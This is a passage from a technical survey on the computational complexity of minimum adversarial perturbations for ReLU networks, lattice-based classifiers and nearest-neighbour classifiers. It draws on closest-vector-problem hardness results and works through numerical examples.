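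*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated folding for a different purpose. Its networks take a single number between 0 and 1, and the problem is to decide whether any input produces a specified output. The input encodes n true-or-false choices as n base-4 digits, each 1 or 3. The permitted values need gaps between them because a ReLU network is continuous and can't jump from one answer to another at a single point. A block two units wide, repeated n times, outputs 0 only near the 2ⁿ valid codes.

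They prove that the question is NP-complete for networks only four units wide. Precision was their main obstacle, because later layers can magnify small errors exponentially. Their question would be trivial for the lattice classifier, which always accepts the origin; the hard part is finding the distance.

### The two-dimensional example

This example uses the earlier basis (2, 0), (1, 3) and target (2.4, 1.7), with k = 2, so coefficients can range from −2 to 2. The table shows how the three folds change the target's two coordinates in this basis and those of the lattice point (3, 3), which both start at 1.

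| | Target, first coordinate | Target, second coordinate | (3, 3), either coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.917 | 0.567 | 1 |
| (u + 2)/4 | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.75 |
| After one fold | 0.542 | 0.717 | 0.5 |
| After two folds | 0.917 | 0.567 | 1 |
| After three folds | 0.167 | 0.867 | 0 |
| Half of that | 0.083 | 0.433 | 0 |

The target's total is 0.517. With η = 0.05, the classifier gives it label 0 and gives (3, 3) label 1.

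The longest basis vector has length 3.16, so ηβ is 0.16 and the minimum perturbation must lie between 1.27 and 1.43. The accepted region around (3, 3) is a small parallelogram, and its nearest point to the target is the corner (2.95, 2.85). The minimum perturbation is the distance to that corner, 1.275, which is very close to the lower bound. With η = 0.005, the minimum perturbation rises to 1.416, while the true distance to the lattice is 1.432.

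### One hidden layer is enough

The thousand layers are needed only to handle enormous coefficients. The CVP instances built from subset sum don't need them, because in every "yes" instance the closest lattice point has only 0s and 1s as coefficients.

Those instances had n basis vectors in n + 1 dimensions, so their basis matrix was not square. We can make it square by adding the vector (M, 0, …, 0), where M is 1 more than the sum of the given numbers. Using this vector changes the first coordinate by at least M, which is more than any selection of the numbers can offset, so adding it creates no new solutions. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, M is 17, and the columns of B are (17, 0, 0, 0), (3, 2, 0, 0), (5, 0, 2, 0) and (8, 0, 0, 2).

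The network now needs only the distance from each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. One hidden layer computes it with four units per coordinate:

max(0, −u) + max(0, u) − 2·max(0, u − ½) + 2·max(0, u − 1)

That is 16 hidden units for this example. The longest basis vector has length 17, so ηβ = 0.17 when η = 0.01. For the total 11, which is 3 + 8, the minimum perturbation from (11, 1, 1, 1) is at most √3, or about 1.73. For the total 10, which no selection adds up to, the minimum perturbation from (10, 1, 1, 1) is at least 2 − 0.17 = 1.83. Deciding whether the minimum perturbation is below 1.8 therefore answers the subset sum question.

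The minimum-perturbation problem is thus NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, although the hard instances still need weights with many digits.

### Why following the gradient can mislead

Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a score changes fastest. Here the attacker would take small steps that reduce S until it falls to η. These steps always seem to make progress, because S falls to 0 at every lattice point in the range. But S has the same value at all of these points, so it doesn't show which is nearest. Even when the coefficients can only be 0 or 1, there are 2ⁿ such points.

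A gradient attack can miss the minimum perturbation when the basis is skewed, as with (2, 0), (5, 3). In this basis the target (2.4, 1.7) has coordinates −0.217 and 0.567. Very small gradient steps first bring the first coordinate up to 0 and then raise the second towards 1. This leads to the lattice point (5, 3), which Babai's rounding also returns, for the same reason. With η = 0.05, the attack enters the accepted region at (4.75, 2.85), a perturbation of 2.62, while the minimum is 1.20, in the valley around (3, 3).

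In the subset sum instances, the gradient helps even less at the start. The target's coordinate for each given number is exactly ½, so S falls equally fast whether the attacker moves that coordinate towards 0 or towards 1. Choosing the right direction for every such coordinate amounts to solving the subset sum problem.

The attacker can still flip the label. Rounding the coordinates of t immediately gives a lattice point, and the classifier accepts that point if its coefficients are in the range.

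### Networks that decode lattices

Corlay and co-authors studied the converse problem, in which the network itself has to find the closest lattice point. Their motivation was communication, where a transmitter sends a lattice point, noise shifts it, and the receiver has to work out which point was sent. If all points are equally likely and the noise is Gaussian, the best guess is the lattice point closest to the received signal. Decoding is then CVP for a lattice known in advance, so the designer can fit the network to it.

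Their method rounds the target's coordinates down and subtracts the corresponding lattice point, which moves the target into the parallelotope spanned by the basis vectors, a slanted box with 2ⁿ corners. The network then finds the lattice point closest to the moved target, and the decoder adds back the point it subtracted. Corlay, Boutros and colleagues (2020), in *Neural network approaches to point lattice decoding*, point out that CVP remains NP-hard when the target is inside this box, since the rounding, subtraction and addition are easy.

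The closest lattice point to a target inside the box is not always a corner. With the basis (2, 0), (101, 3), the target (2.4, 1.7) moves to (58.4, 1.7) inside the box, and the closest lattice point is then (59, 3), whose first coefficient is −21. Corlay and colleagues call a basis Voronoi-reduced if the closest point is always a corner. They prove that some well-known dense lattices have such a basis and that the Leech lattice, a very dense lattice in 24 dimensions, has none.

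With a Voronoi-reduced basis, each coefficient is 0 or 1, and a boundary made of flat pieces separates the two cases. The size of the network depends on the number of pieces. For the lattice Aₙ, which has a basis of n equally long vectors at 60° to one another, Corlay and colleagues' formula for the number of pieces simplifies to (n + 1)2ⁿ⁻². They prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs at least (n − 1)2ⁿ⁻² neurons to decode Aₙ optimally.

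A deep network can avoid this by folding. Swapping two basis vectors of Aₙ leaves the lattice unchanged, so the network can reflect the target across the plane midway between them whenever it lies on the wrong side. A reflection is an absolute value in rotated coordinates, which takes two ReLU units. For one coefficient, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 reflections are enough, and they amount to sorting n − 1 numbers. Only 2n − 1 pieces of the boundary then remain. (The first paper prints 2n + 1, but its own proof counts 2(n − 1) + 1.)

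| Dimension of Aₙ | Pieces before folding | Minimum neurons with one hidden layer | Pieces after folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 2,816 | 2,304 | 19 |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 99 |

The deep network's depth grows as n² and its width as n. To find all n coefficients, the decoder runs n such networks in parallel. Folding also reduces the boundary to 6n − 12 pieces for the lattice Dₙ and to 12n − 40 for Eₙ in six to eight dimensions, although the bases used for these two lattices don't guarantee perfect decoding.

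These results are consistent with the NP-hardness of CVP in general lattices. A polynomial-size network that decodes Aₙ is a fast algorithm for CVP in Aₙ, so CVP is easy for this family. The folding depends on symmetries that an arbitrary lattice doesn't have.

Random lattices were also easier for small networks to decode. Corlay and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers and needed about 65,000 parameters for near-optimal decoding of E₈, whose box has only 256 corners. Networks for the random lattices that describe multi-antenna radio links could be much smaller relative to the dimension. They suggest this is because noise rarely carries a point far, so only nearby lattice points matter. In 16 dimensions, a ball around the origin with radius √2 times the lattice's minimum distance contained 361 points on average for a random lattice, compared with 588,481 for the dense Barnes–Wall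 lattice. A network can therefore make few errors on typical noise without representing most of the boundary, but an attacker's target need not look like typical noise.

In *A lattice-based approach to the expressivity of deep ReLU neural networks*, Corlay, Boutros and colleagues (2019) give the published construction most similar to the tent-map classifier. They extend the decoding boundary to a region 2ᴹ times as wide in all but one of the basis directions. M blocks of layers, each based on a sawtooth function, then bring any point back to the original box. They remark that conventional methods can do this step just as well.

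### How artificial the classifier is

Nobody trains a model like the lattice classifier. Its accepted region is a set of tiny cells around lattice points that fill a fraction (2η)ⁿ/n! of the space inside the permitted range. This fraction is 0.5% in the two-dimensional example and about 10⁻³²⁸ in 100 dimensions with η = 0.01. A random sample of inputs would almost never include one with label 1, so a model that always outputs 0 would fit the data perfectly.

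Training would also be unlikely to find the folding layers. Corlay and colleagues report that even a one-dimensional triangle wave is very difficult to learn with the usual methods, although a deep network can represent it easily. The wave also depends on each layer having a slope of 2. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that if smaller weights scale the tent map to less than half its height, repeating it produces no new teeth and only shrinks the original one. The advantage of depth for this function therefore disappears when networks are compared by the size of their weights instead of the number of neurons.

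The one-layer version needs no folding, but its weights must still encode a hard subset sum instance, and the input must be the matching target. The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find the minimum perturbation for other inputs to the same network, or for someone who knows a better basis of the lattice, which can serve as a trapdoor.

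## How closely the minimum can be approximated in the worst case

An attacker rarely needs the exact minimum perturbation, since one twice as large may work as well, so the hardness of finding the exact minimum matters much less if a fast algorithm can come close to it. For the closest vector problem (CVP), complexity theorists have proved that increasingly rough approximations are also hard, with the largest step in August 2026. Through the lattice classifier, these results also apply to minimum perturbations. For ReLU networks in general, a direct reduction from logical formulas gives a far stronger result without using lattices.

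### CVP from exact answers to factors near √n

Van Emde Boas's 1981 proof shows only that solving CVP exactly is NP-hard. In 1997, Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk proved that approximating CVP within any constant factor, however large, is also NP-hard. In 2003, Dinur, Kindler, Raz and Safra raised the factor to n^(c/log log n), where n is the dimension of the lattice and c is a constant. This grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

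Nobody improved on that for more than 20 years. The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert said in *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, that hardness for an approximation factor of even a tiny fixed power of n had seemed likely to be false.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a proof of that. An AI model found the argument and formalised it in the proof checker Lean. The factor is n^(1/400), as Weisstein records, which is barely above 1 at any realistic size and reaches 2 only when the lattice has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, dimensions. But according to Peikert, better bookkeeping in the same proof already gives n^(1/28), and within days other people using AI models had reached n^(1/8) and then almost √n.

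The last of these results comes from Song (2026), *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword*, a preprint that the Cryptology ePrint Archive received on 11 August. The preprint proves that approximating the Euclidean closest vector problem within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) is NP-hard for every fixed ε > 0. In October, Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, explained the proof step by step and proved hardness for the same factors with a more efficient construction.

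Even Gao's smaller lattices are enormous. For a gap of n^(1/4), their dimension grows roughly as the 27th power of the number of variables and clauses in the original formula, compared with the 42nd power in Song's version. For a formula with 100 variables and clauses, that is more than 10⁵⁴ dimensions. For a gap of n^0.45, the powers are 464 for Gao and 842 for Song. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with size, and these instances are far too large to write down.

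### How a formula becomes a lattice

OpenAI's reduction starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". It has to produce a lattice and a target that are close together if the formula is satisfiable and far apart if it isn't, without first determining whether it is satisfiable. Dinur and colleagues did this with the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs, which is notoriously intricate. OpenAI's reduction converts the formula directly into an error-correcting code and then converts the code into a lattice.

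Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every ℓₚ Norm with p > 2*, adapted the encoding to the shortest vector problem. They first turn a truth assignment into a polynomial over a finite field. For example, if the first of two variables is true and the second is false, the polynomial f(X) = 1 − X, with arithmetic modulo 7, stores both truth values because it equals 1 at X = 0 and 0 at X = 1. At the remaining points 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, its values are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2.

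The second step writes these values into a table. Each row belongs to one of the remaining points and has seven entries, one for each possible value. The entry for the correct value is 1 and the others are 0, so row 2 has its 1 in column 6, row 3 in column 5, and so on. This makes the conditions on the polynomial linear. In a correct table, multiplying each entry by its column number and adding up each row gives 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, which lie on a straight line modulo 7. With squared column numbers, the sums are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, which are the values of the quadratic (1 − X)². The reduction requires such sums, called moments, to fit polynomials of low degree for many powers of the column number. Further tables, one for each way of satisfying each clause, link the polynomial to the formula.

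A satisfying assignment gives a table with a single 1 in each row. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the linear conditions still have solutions, but every solution has many more nonzero entries. Gao's account of Song's proof explains this by arranging the moments of any solution in a matrix. If the matrix has high rank, the table must have many nonzero entries to produce it. If the rank is low, the moments follow a short recurrence from which one can recover a satisfying assignment, so this case cannot occur when the formula is unsatisfiable.

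Finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries is the nearest codeword problem, which is to find the bit string in a set defined by linear equations (a code) that differs from a target string in the fewest places. This problem becomes CVP on the lattice of all integer vectors whose pattern of even and odd entries is a codeword. For each codeword, the closest such vector to the target differs from it by 1 in every place where the parities differ and by 0 elsewhere. The squared Euclidean distance from the target to the lattice is therefore the smallest number of differing places, so an approximation factor for codes becomes its square root for lattices. OpenAI's factor for codes is n^(1/200) and Song's is n^(1−ε).

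### Short proofs at √n

Song's exponent is the best we can hope for. Aharonov and Regev proved in 2005 that at a gap of about √n, both answers to the CVP question have short proofs. For a "yes", the proof is the nearby lattice point. It is more surprising that a short proof can also show that no lattice point is nearby.

The proof uses the dual lattice, which consists of the vectors w whose inner product with every lattice point is a whole number. Each such w slices space into evenly spaced parallel planes on which w·x is a whole number, and every lattice point lies on one of the planes. The quantity cos(2πw·t) is 1 if the target t lies on a plane and −1 if it is midway between two. The prover supplies a list of dual vectors, and the verifier computes the average F of these cosines. If t is at distance d from the lattice, the inequality cos φ ≥ 1 − φ²/2 gives

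F ≥ 1 − 2π²σ²d²

where σ² is the largest average of (w·e)² over the list for any direction e of length 1. A list with a low average therefore proves that the target is far away. The verifier has to check σ² because the planes of a long dual vector are so close together that even a target very near the lattice can fall between them.

For example, the lattice of all whole-number points in 100 dimensions is its own dual. If the target is (½, …, ½) and the list consists of the 100 unit vectors along the axes, then each cosine is −1, so F = −1, and σ² is 1/100. The inequality gives d ≥ 10/π, or about 3.18, while the true distance is 5.

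For any lattice, dual vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution make a suitable list whenever the target is far enough from the lattice. The argument only needs such a list to exist and gives no fast way to find one. Gao (2026), in *Improving the Constant in the Aharonov–Regev Theorem*, derives a gap of 100√n from the original proof. Adding two checks on how the average changes near the target lowers the gap to c√n for any constant c > 0.3676.

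If CVP were NP-hard at such a gap, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. The proof would translate the formula into a lattice and a target, then list the dual vectors. NP would then equal coNP, which few theorists believe. *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission* (Aggarwal and Morolia, 2026) gives a weaker kind of proof, in which the verifier asks random questions, at a gap of about √(n/log n). The open range between that gap and n^(1/2−ε) is narrow.

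Short proofs are not fast algorithms, however. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that achieves a factor of √n, or even of n¹⁰.

### What algorithms achieve

Babai's nearest-plane algorithm is a more careful version of the rounding method. It divides the lattice into parallel layers, picks the layer nearest to the target, and repeats this inside that layer until it reaches a point. After LLL has improved the basis, the point it finds is at most 2^(n/2) times as far from the target as the closest lattice point. In 100 dimensions, this bound is about 10¹⁵. Micciancio and Voulgaris reduced the exponent to the order of n log log n / log n, still in polynomial time.

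Exact answers take exponential time. Aggarwal and Morolia list the main methods for the Euclidean norm:

| Method | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration (Kannan) | about n^(n/2) | polynomial |
| Computing the region of points nearest to the origin (Micciancio and Voulgaris) | about 2^(2n) | exponential |
| Sampling lattice points from a Gaussian (Aggarwal, Dadush and Stephens-Davidowitz) | about 2ⁿ | exponential |

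Accepting a large enough constant factor reduces the time only to about 2^(0.802n). Exact methods for other norms were slower until recently, when Aggarwal and Morolia gave the first 2^(O(n))-time algorithm for a non-Euclidean norm, covering the ℓₚ norms with 1 < p < 2. They write the function e^(−|z|ᵖ) as a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, which reduces the problem to Euclidean CVP on randomly stretched lattices.

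NP-hardness doesn't show whether these exponents are close to the best possible. *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (Aggarwal and Kumar, 2022) points out that an algorithm taking 2^(n/100) steps would be consistent with P ≠ NP, yet would break all the lattice-based cryptosystems considered practical. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, CVP takes exponential time in the dimension. A sharper version of the hypothesis, SETH, implies that no algorithm solves CVP much faster than 2ⁿ in ℓₚ norms where p is not an even number.

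The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is an exception. Aggarwal and Kumar show that a Euclidean CVP instance can be compressed to a length that is a fixed power of n, whereas formulas with k literals per clause need almost nᵏ bits. A polynomial-time reduction that handled every k would therefore compress some formulas below that length, which would have consequences that most theorists think false. The Euclidean norm is also an exception for the version of CVP with coefficients 0 and 1, which came up with the text detector. *On Beating 2ⁿ for the Closest Vector Problem* (Abboud and Kumar, 2025) proves that in this norm, that version is equivalent to satisfying as many two-literal clauses as possible.

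Joglekar, Shinde and Agarkar (2026), in *Adversary Lower Bounds for Lattice Problems*, prove a lower bound that needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to algorithms that measure distances by querying a black box. They hide exponentially many small dents in the Euclidean norm and show that any such algorithm needs 2^(Ω(n)) queries to approximate the minimum within a constant factor below 2/√3, or about 1.155. The black box returns lengths of vectors, not a classifier's outputs, so the result does not limit an attacker who probes a spam filter with test messages.

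### From lattices to minimum perturbations

The lattice classifier's minimum perturbation at a target falls short of the target's distance from the lattice by at most the small tolerance ηβ. Suppose that distance is either at most r or more than γr, with r at least 1. If ηβ is ½, the minimum perturbation is at most r in the first case and more than γr − ½ in the second, so the two cases still differ by a factor of at least γ − ½. Song's theorem therefore implies that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm approximates the minimum ℓ₂ perturbation of every ReLU network with n inputs within a factor of n^(1/2−ε).

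The networks for these instances are also much more ordinary than the one with a thousand layers. After reordering the coordinates, the lattice built from a code has a basis of two kinds of vectors: codewords, each with a single 1 among the leading coordinates, and vectors whose only nonzero entry is a 2. The closest lattice point can be taken to be a codeword, whose entries are all 0 or 1. Its coefficients in this basis then lie between −n/2 and 1, and about log₂ n + 1 folds cover that range. For 1,000 inputs, this means 11 hidden layers and about 24,000 units. The inverse of the basis matrix contains only 0, 1, ½ and −½, so the network doesn't need thousands of bits of precision.

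In the ℓ₁ norm, the distance to this lattice is the number of differing places rather than its square root, so the factor for minimum ℓ₁ perturbations is n^(1−ε).

The √n barrier also applies, but only to classifiers of this type. A list of dual vectors that proves a target is far from the lattice also proves that the classifier's minimum perturbation is large. Other networks need not have such certificates.

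### A direct reduction with an unlimited gap

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) builds a ReLU network that checks a formula directly, using one input per variable and two hidden layers. The paper uses this construction to classify several security questions about neural networks.

The first hidden layer computes two truth values for each variable. For a variable with input z, the value for "true" is 2(z − ½) and the value for "false" is 2(½ − z), both clipped to [0, 1]. The variable is fully true at z = 1, fully false at z = 0, and neither at z = ½. The second hidden layer adds the truth values of the three literals in each clause and caps the sum at 1. The output M is the total of these capped sums over all m clauses.

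On inputs made of 0s and 1s, M is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, rounding each coordinate to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise never decreases M. A clause that is false after rounding had only literals with truth value 0 before, so it contributed nothing to M, and every other clause contributed at most 1. Hence M reaches m at some input if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds m − 1 if it isn't.

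Let a classifier give label 1 when M is at least m − ½, and start from the input (½, …, ½), where M = 0. Every combination of 0s and 1s is at ℓ∞ distance ½ from this input, so if the formula is satisfiable, the minimum perturbation is at most ½. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no input gets label 1 and the minimum perturbation is infinite.

Someone might object that a classifier which never changes its label is a degenerate case. A fallback region removes it. Choose a large number D and give label 1 when

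M + m·max(0, z₁ − D) ≥ m − ½

where z₁ is the first input. The added term is zero until z₁ exceeds D, and at z₁ = D + 1 it is m, which is enough to flip the label by itself. For an unsatisfiable formula the minimum perturbation now lies between D − ½ and D + ½. The gap between the two cases is at least 2D − 1.

For example, only a = b = true satisfies all three of the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b", which have two literals each to keep the numbers simple. Raising both inputs from 0.5 to 0.875 gives "true" the value 0.75 for both variables. The clauses then contribute 1, 0.75 and 0.75, for the required total of 2.5, so the minimum perturbation is 0.375. Adding the clause "not a or not b" makes the formula unsatisfiable. M is then at most 3 and the threshold is 3.5, so with D = 1,000 the first input has to rise to 1000.125, which increases the minimum perturbation to 999.625.

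D can be exponentially large, because writing down 2^(n²) takes only about n² bits. Halving z₁ in each of many extra layers avoids large weights. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates minimum perturbations of ReLU networks within a factor of 2^(nᵏ), for any fixed k. The same holds in the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms, where the satisfying inputs are at distances n/2 and √n/2 from the starting point, respectively.

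The result can hardly be made stronger. If a network's weights and input have finitely many digits, the nearest point with another label solves a linear or convex problem with the same data. Its distance from the input, if neither zero nor infinite, therefore lies between 2^(−q) and 2^q, where q is a polynomial in the length of the description of the network and input. An algorithm that always answers "1" is then correct to within a factor of 2^q.

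Input limits like those on pixel values rule out exponential gaps, though finding the exact minimum can still be hard. Pixels usually have 256 brightness levels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, any change has an ℓ∞ size between 1/255 and 1, so if some change flips the classification, the guess 1/16 is always within a factor of 16 of the minimum.

An earlier theorem rules out a much smaller approximation factor. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm approximates the minimum ℓ₁ perturbation of a ReLU network within a factor of about the natural logarithm of its number of neurons, which is about 9 for 10,000 neurons. The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even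 algorithms that take 2^(Nᶜ) steps cannot achieve this factor, where N is the number of neurons and c is some constant below 1.

| Starting problem | Norm | Factor that is out of reach unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Set cover (Weng and colleagues) | ℓ₁ | about ln N for N neurons |
| Nearest codeword (Song), through a lattice | ℓ₁ | n^(1−ε) for n inputs |
| CVP (Song) | ℓ₂ | n^(1/2−ε) for n inputs |
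| 3SAT, with the fallback region | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ | 2^(nᵏ) for n inputs and any fixed k |

Reducing from lattice problems therefore doesn't improve the worst-case factor for ReLU networks in general. It does give a family of classifiers for which approximation is hard up to some factor, but for which an attacker who knows the basis can always get within a factor of 2^(n/2) of the minimum. No comparable guarantee exists for the formula networks. Cryptography also relies on a well-studied theory of random lattice instances. Peikert told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that cryptographers use related lattice problems with approximation factors such as n or n^1.5. These factors are above √n, so the NP-hardness results don't cover them.

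### One classifier and many inputs

All of these reductions build a new network for every instance, but an attacker usually faces one trained classifier and many inputs, so they could study the classifier for months and reuse what they learn. The corresponding lattice problem is CVP with preprocessing (CVPP). The algorithm first receives only the lattice and has unlimited time to prepare a hint of polynomial length. It then receives a target and must answer quickly.

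Exact CVPP remains hard. Liu, Feng and Pan (2026), in *Exact CVP Is NP-Complete for Principal Cyclotomic Ideals*, fix a single lattice for each problem size and encode the whole instance in the target and the distance threshold. They reduce from the problem of choosing triples from a list so that every item occurs exactly once. If a solution exists, the squared distance from the target to the lattice equals the threshold, and otherwise it is larger by at least 4. A fast algorithm for CVPP on these lattices would put NP inside P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve with a short hint for each input length. Most theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP.

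The gap of 4 is wide enough for the lattice classifier, so for every input size there is one fixed ReLU network whose exact minimum perturbation is hard to compute, even with unlimited time to preprocess the network. Khot, Popat and Vishnoi proved in 2012 that, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, CVPP is also hard to approximate within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)). This factor grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

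Preprocessing does help with rough approximations. The list of dual vectors from the √n proof can serve as the hint, because the vectors can be drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on the lattice. After suitable rescaling, the average cosine over this full distribution is at least e^(−πd²) for a target at distance d and practically zero for targets beyond about 0.4√n. A list of polynomial length is long enough to distinguish averages of 1/n or 1/n² from zero, which corresponds to distances up to about √(log n). Someone with this hint can therefore quickly estimate distances to within a factor of about √(n/log n).

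Finding a nearby lattice point is harder than estimating the distance. *On the Closest Vector Problem with a Distance Guarantee* (Dadush, Regev and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2014) shows that a hint of about n vectors, computed in advance from the lattice, lets a fast algorithm find a lattice point whose distance is within a factor of order n of the minimum. Without a hint, the best factors known for fast algorithms are nearly exponential. An attacker who computes the hint once for a fixed lattice classifier can therefore find much smaller perturbations for every later input.

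Other ReLU networks allow no such saving. We can show this by encoding the formula in the input instead of the weights. The network has one extra input for every possible three-literal clause on n variables, set to 4D if the clause is in the formula and 0 if it isn't. It maps values of these inputs below D to 0 and values above 3D to 4D, and interpolates linearly in between. It outputs label 1 when the total shortfall in satisfying the selected clauses is at most ½.

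With the variables at ½ as before, a satisfiable formula again has a minimum perturbation of at most ½ in the ℓ∞ norm. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker has to change the inputs that select its clauses, and changes smaller than D have no effect. Lowering all the selected clauses' inputs by 3D deletes the clauses and flips the label, so the minimum perturbation is between D and 3D. Because the network is the same for all formulas with n variables, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate its minimum perturbations within a factor of 2D, even with a polynomial-length hint about the network, unless NP is contained in P/poly. D can be exponentially large.

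## Which classifiers have an easy minimum perturbation and which a hard one

Minimum perturbations are hard to compute for ReLU networks in general, but for some common classifiers a fast algorithm finds them exactly. The size of the minimum perturbation is the distance from the input to the region with another label. Computing it is easy if that region is convex or consists of few enough convex pieces to check one by one. It tends to become hard when a classifier with a short description splits the region into exponentially many pieces.

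### Nearest neighbours

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each input the label of the closest one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, gave the first algorithm that computes its minimum perturbation. Suppose the input z has label A, and pick a stored point b with another label. A changed input x can lose label A to b once it is at least as close to b as to every stored point a with label A, that is, once ‖x − b‖₂² ≤ ‖x − a‖₂². The term ‖x‖₂² occurs on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear inequality:

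(b − a)·x ≥ (‖b‖₂² − ‖a‖₂²)/2

The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex region with flat sides. Finding the point in this region nearest to z is a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms for such convex programs have existed since 1980. The attacker solves one program for each stored point with another label and takes the smallest distance. For changes measured in ℓ₁ or ℓ∞, the programs become linear.

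For example, let the stored points with label A be (0, 0) and (6, 2), let (2, 4) have label B, and let the input be (3, 0). The two inequalities simplify to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 5 and 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 5. The nearest point that satisfies both is (3, 1), which is equally far from all three stored points, so the minimum perturbation is 1. Moving straight toward the B point requires a perturbation of 1.18. Earlier work had assumed that the best change always lies on a line from the input to a stored point with another label, and Wang and colleagues show that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. The distance to a single boundary line gives a lower bound without solving any program, and the larger of the two bounds here is 0.89.

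On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each test image has about 54,000 programs, but lower bounds of this kind ruled out all but 2.5 on average. The mean minimum perturbation was 1.49, compared with 1.85 from moving toward a nearby image with another label.

Wang and colleagues also compared this nearest-neighbour classifier with a small convolutional ReLU network. On unaltered MNIST images, the network made fewer errors (1.1% against 3.4%). With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error rate was 27%, while an attack raised the network's to 82%, so the classifier whose minimum perturbation is easy to compute was the more robust one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the error rates under attack were much closer, at 78% and 82%.

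The same method doesn't solve the closest vector problem, although the goal there is also to find the nearest of many points. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores each point individually, so handling them in turn takes polynomial time. A lattice basis of 100 vectors describes infinitely many points, and still describes 2¹⁰⁰ if the coefficients can only be 0 or 1. An attack on a classifier that stored all 2¹⁰⁰ points would also take time polynomial in the classifier's size, but the classifier would be too large to write down.

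### More neighbours and other distances

Many nearest-neighbour classifiers let the k closest examples vote. To win a vote among nine neighbours, the attacker needs five points with the rival label to be closer to the input than all but four of the points with the original label. Each choice of these nine points gives a separate quadratic program, so with 500 stored points per label there are about 7 × 10²⁰ programs.

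Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, prove that finding the minimum perturbation for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes polynomial time for every fixed k but is NP-complete when k is part of the input. They reduce from finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, which also shows that the exponent of the running time very probably has to grow with k. Wang and colleagues can still bound the minimum quickly, but the bounds get looser as k grows. In distinguishing the digits 0 and 8, their average lower and upper bounds were 2.27 and 2.49 with one neighbour, and 2.18 and 3.79 with nine.

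The distance that the classifier itself uses matters even more. A nearest-prototype classifier works like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier but stores a few learned points instead of the training examples. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, determined the complexity for every combination of three distances and three attack norms:

| Distance used by the classifier | ℓ₁ change | ℓ₂ change | ℓ∞ change |
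|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ₂ | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Only the ℓ₂ distance gives flat boundaries between prototypes. With the ℓ₁ distance, finding the minimum perturbation is hard even with two prototypes. This follows from a short reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of positive numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Let the numbers be a₁, …, aₙ with total D. The starting point is the origin, the prototype with the current label is at (a₁, …, aₙ), and the rival is at (2a₁, …, 2aₙ).

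Raising coordinate i from 0 to aᵢ brings the input closer to both prototypes by the same amount, so this movement is wasted. Between aᵢ and 2aᵢ, each unit brings the input one unit closer to the rival and takes it one unit away from the other prototype. The rival starts D farther away, so the attacker needs D/2 units of useful movement. To get them, the attacker must use coordinates whose numbers add up to at least D/2, and the wasted movement equals that sum. The minimum ℓ₁ perturbation is therefore D if the list can be split into two parts with equal sums, and more than D if it can't. For 3, 5 and 8, the minimum equals the total, 16. For 3, 5 and 10, the total is 18, but the minimum is 19, made up of 9 units of useful movement and 10 of wasted movement.

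In the ℓ∞ norm, moving one coordinate doesn't use up any of the budget for the others, so the attacker no longer has to choose between coordinates and the problem becomes easy.

### ReLU networks: patterns, inputs and depth

Once the on–off pattern of a ReLU network is fixed, finding the nearest point with another label is a convex problem like those for nearest neighbours. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses linear programs to prove that certification is in coNP for the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms. Wurm notes that the proof fails for ℓ₂, where the limit on the size of the change is no longer linear. For ReLU networks, the quadratic programs above extend the result to ℓ₂.

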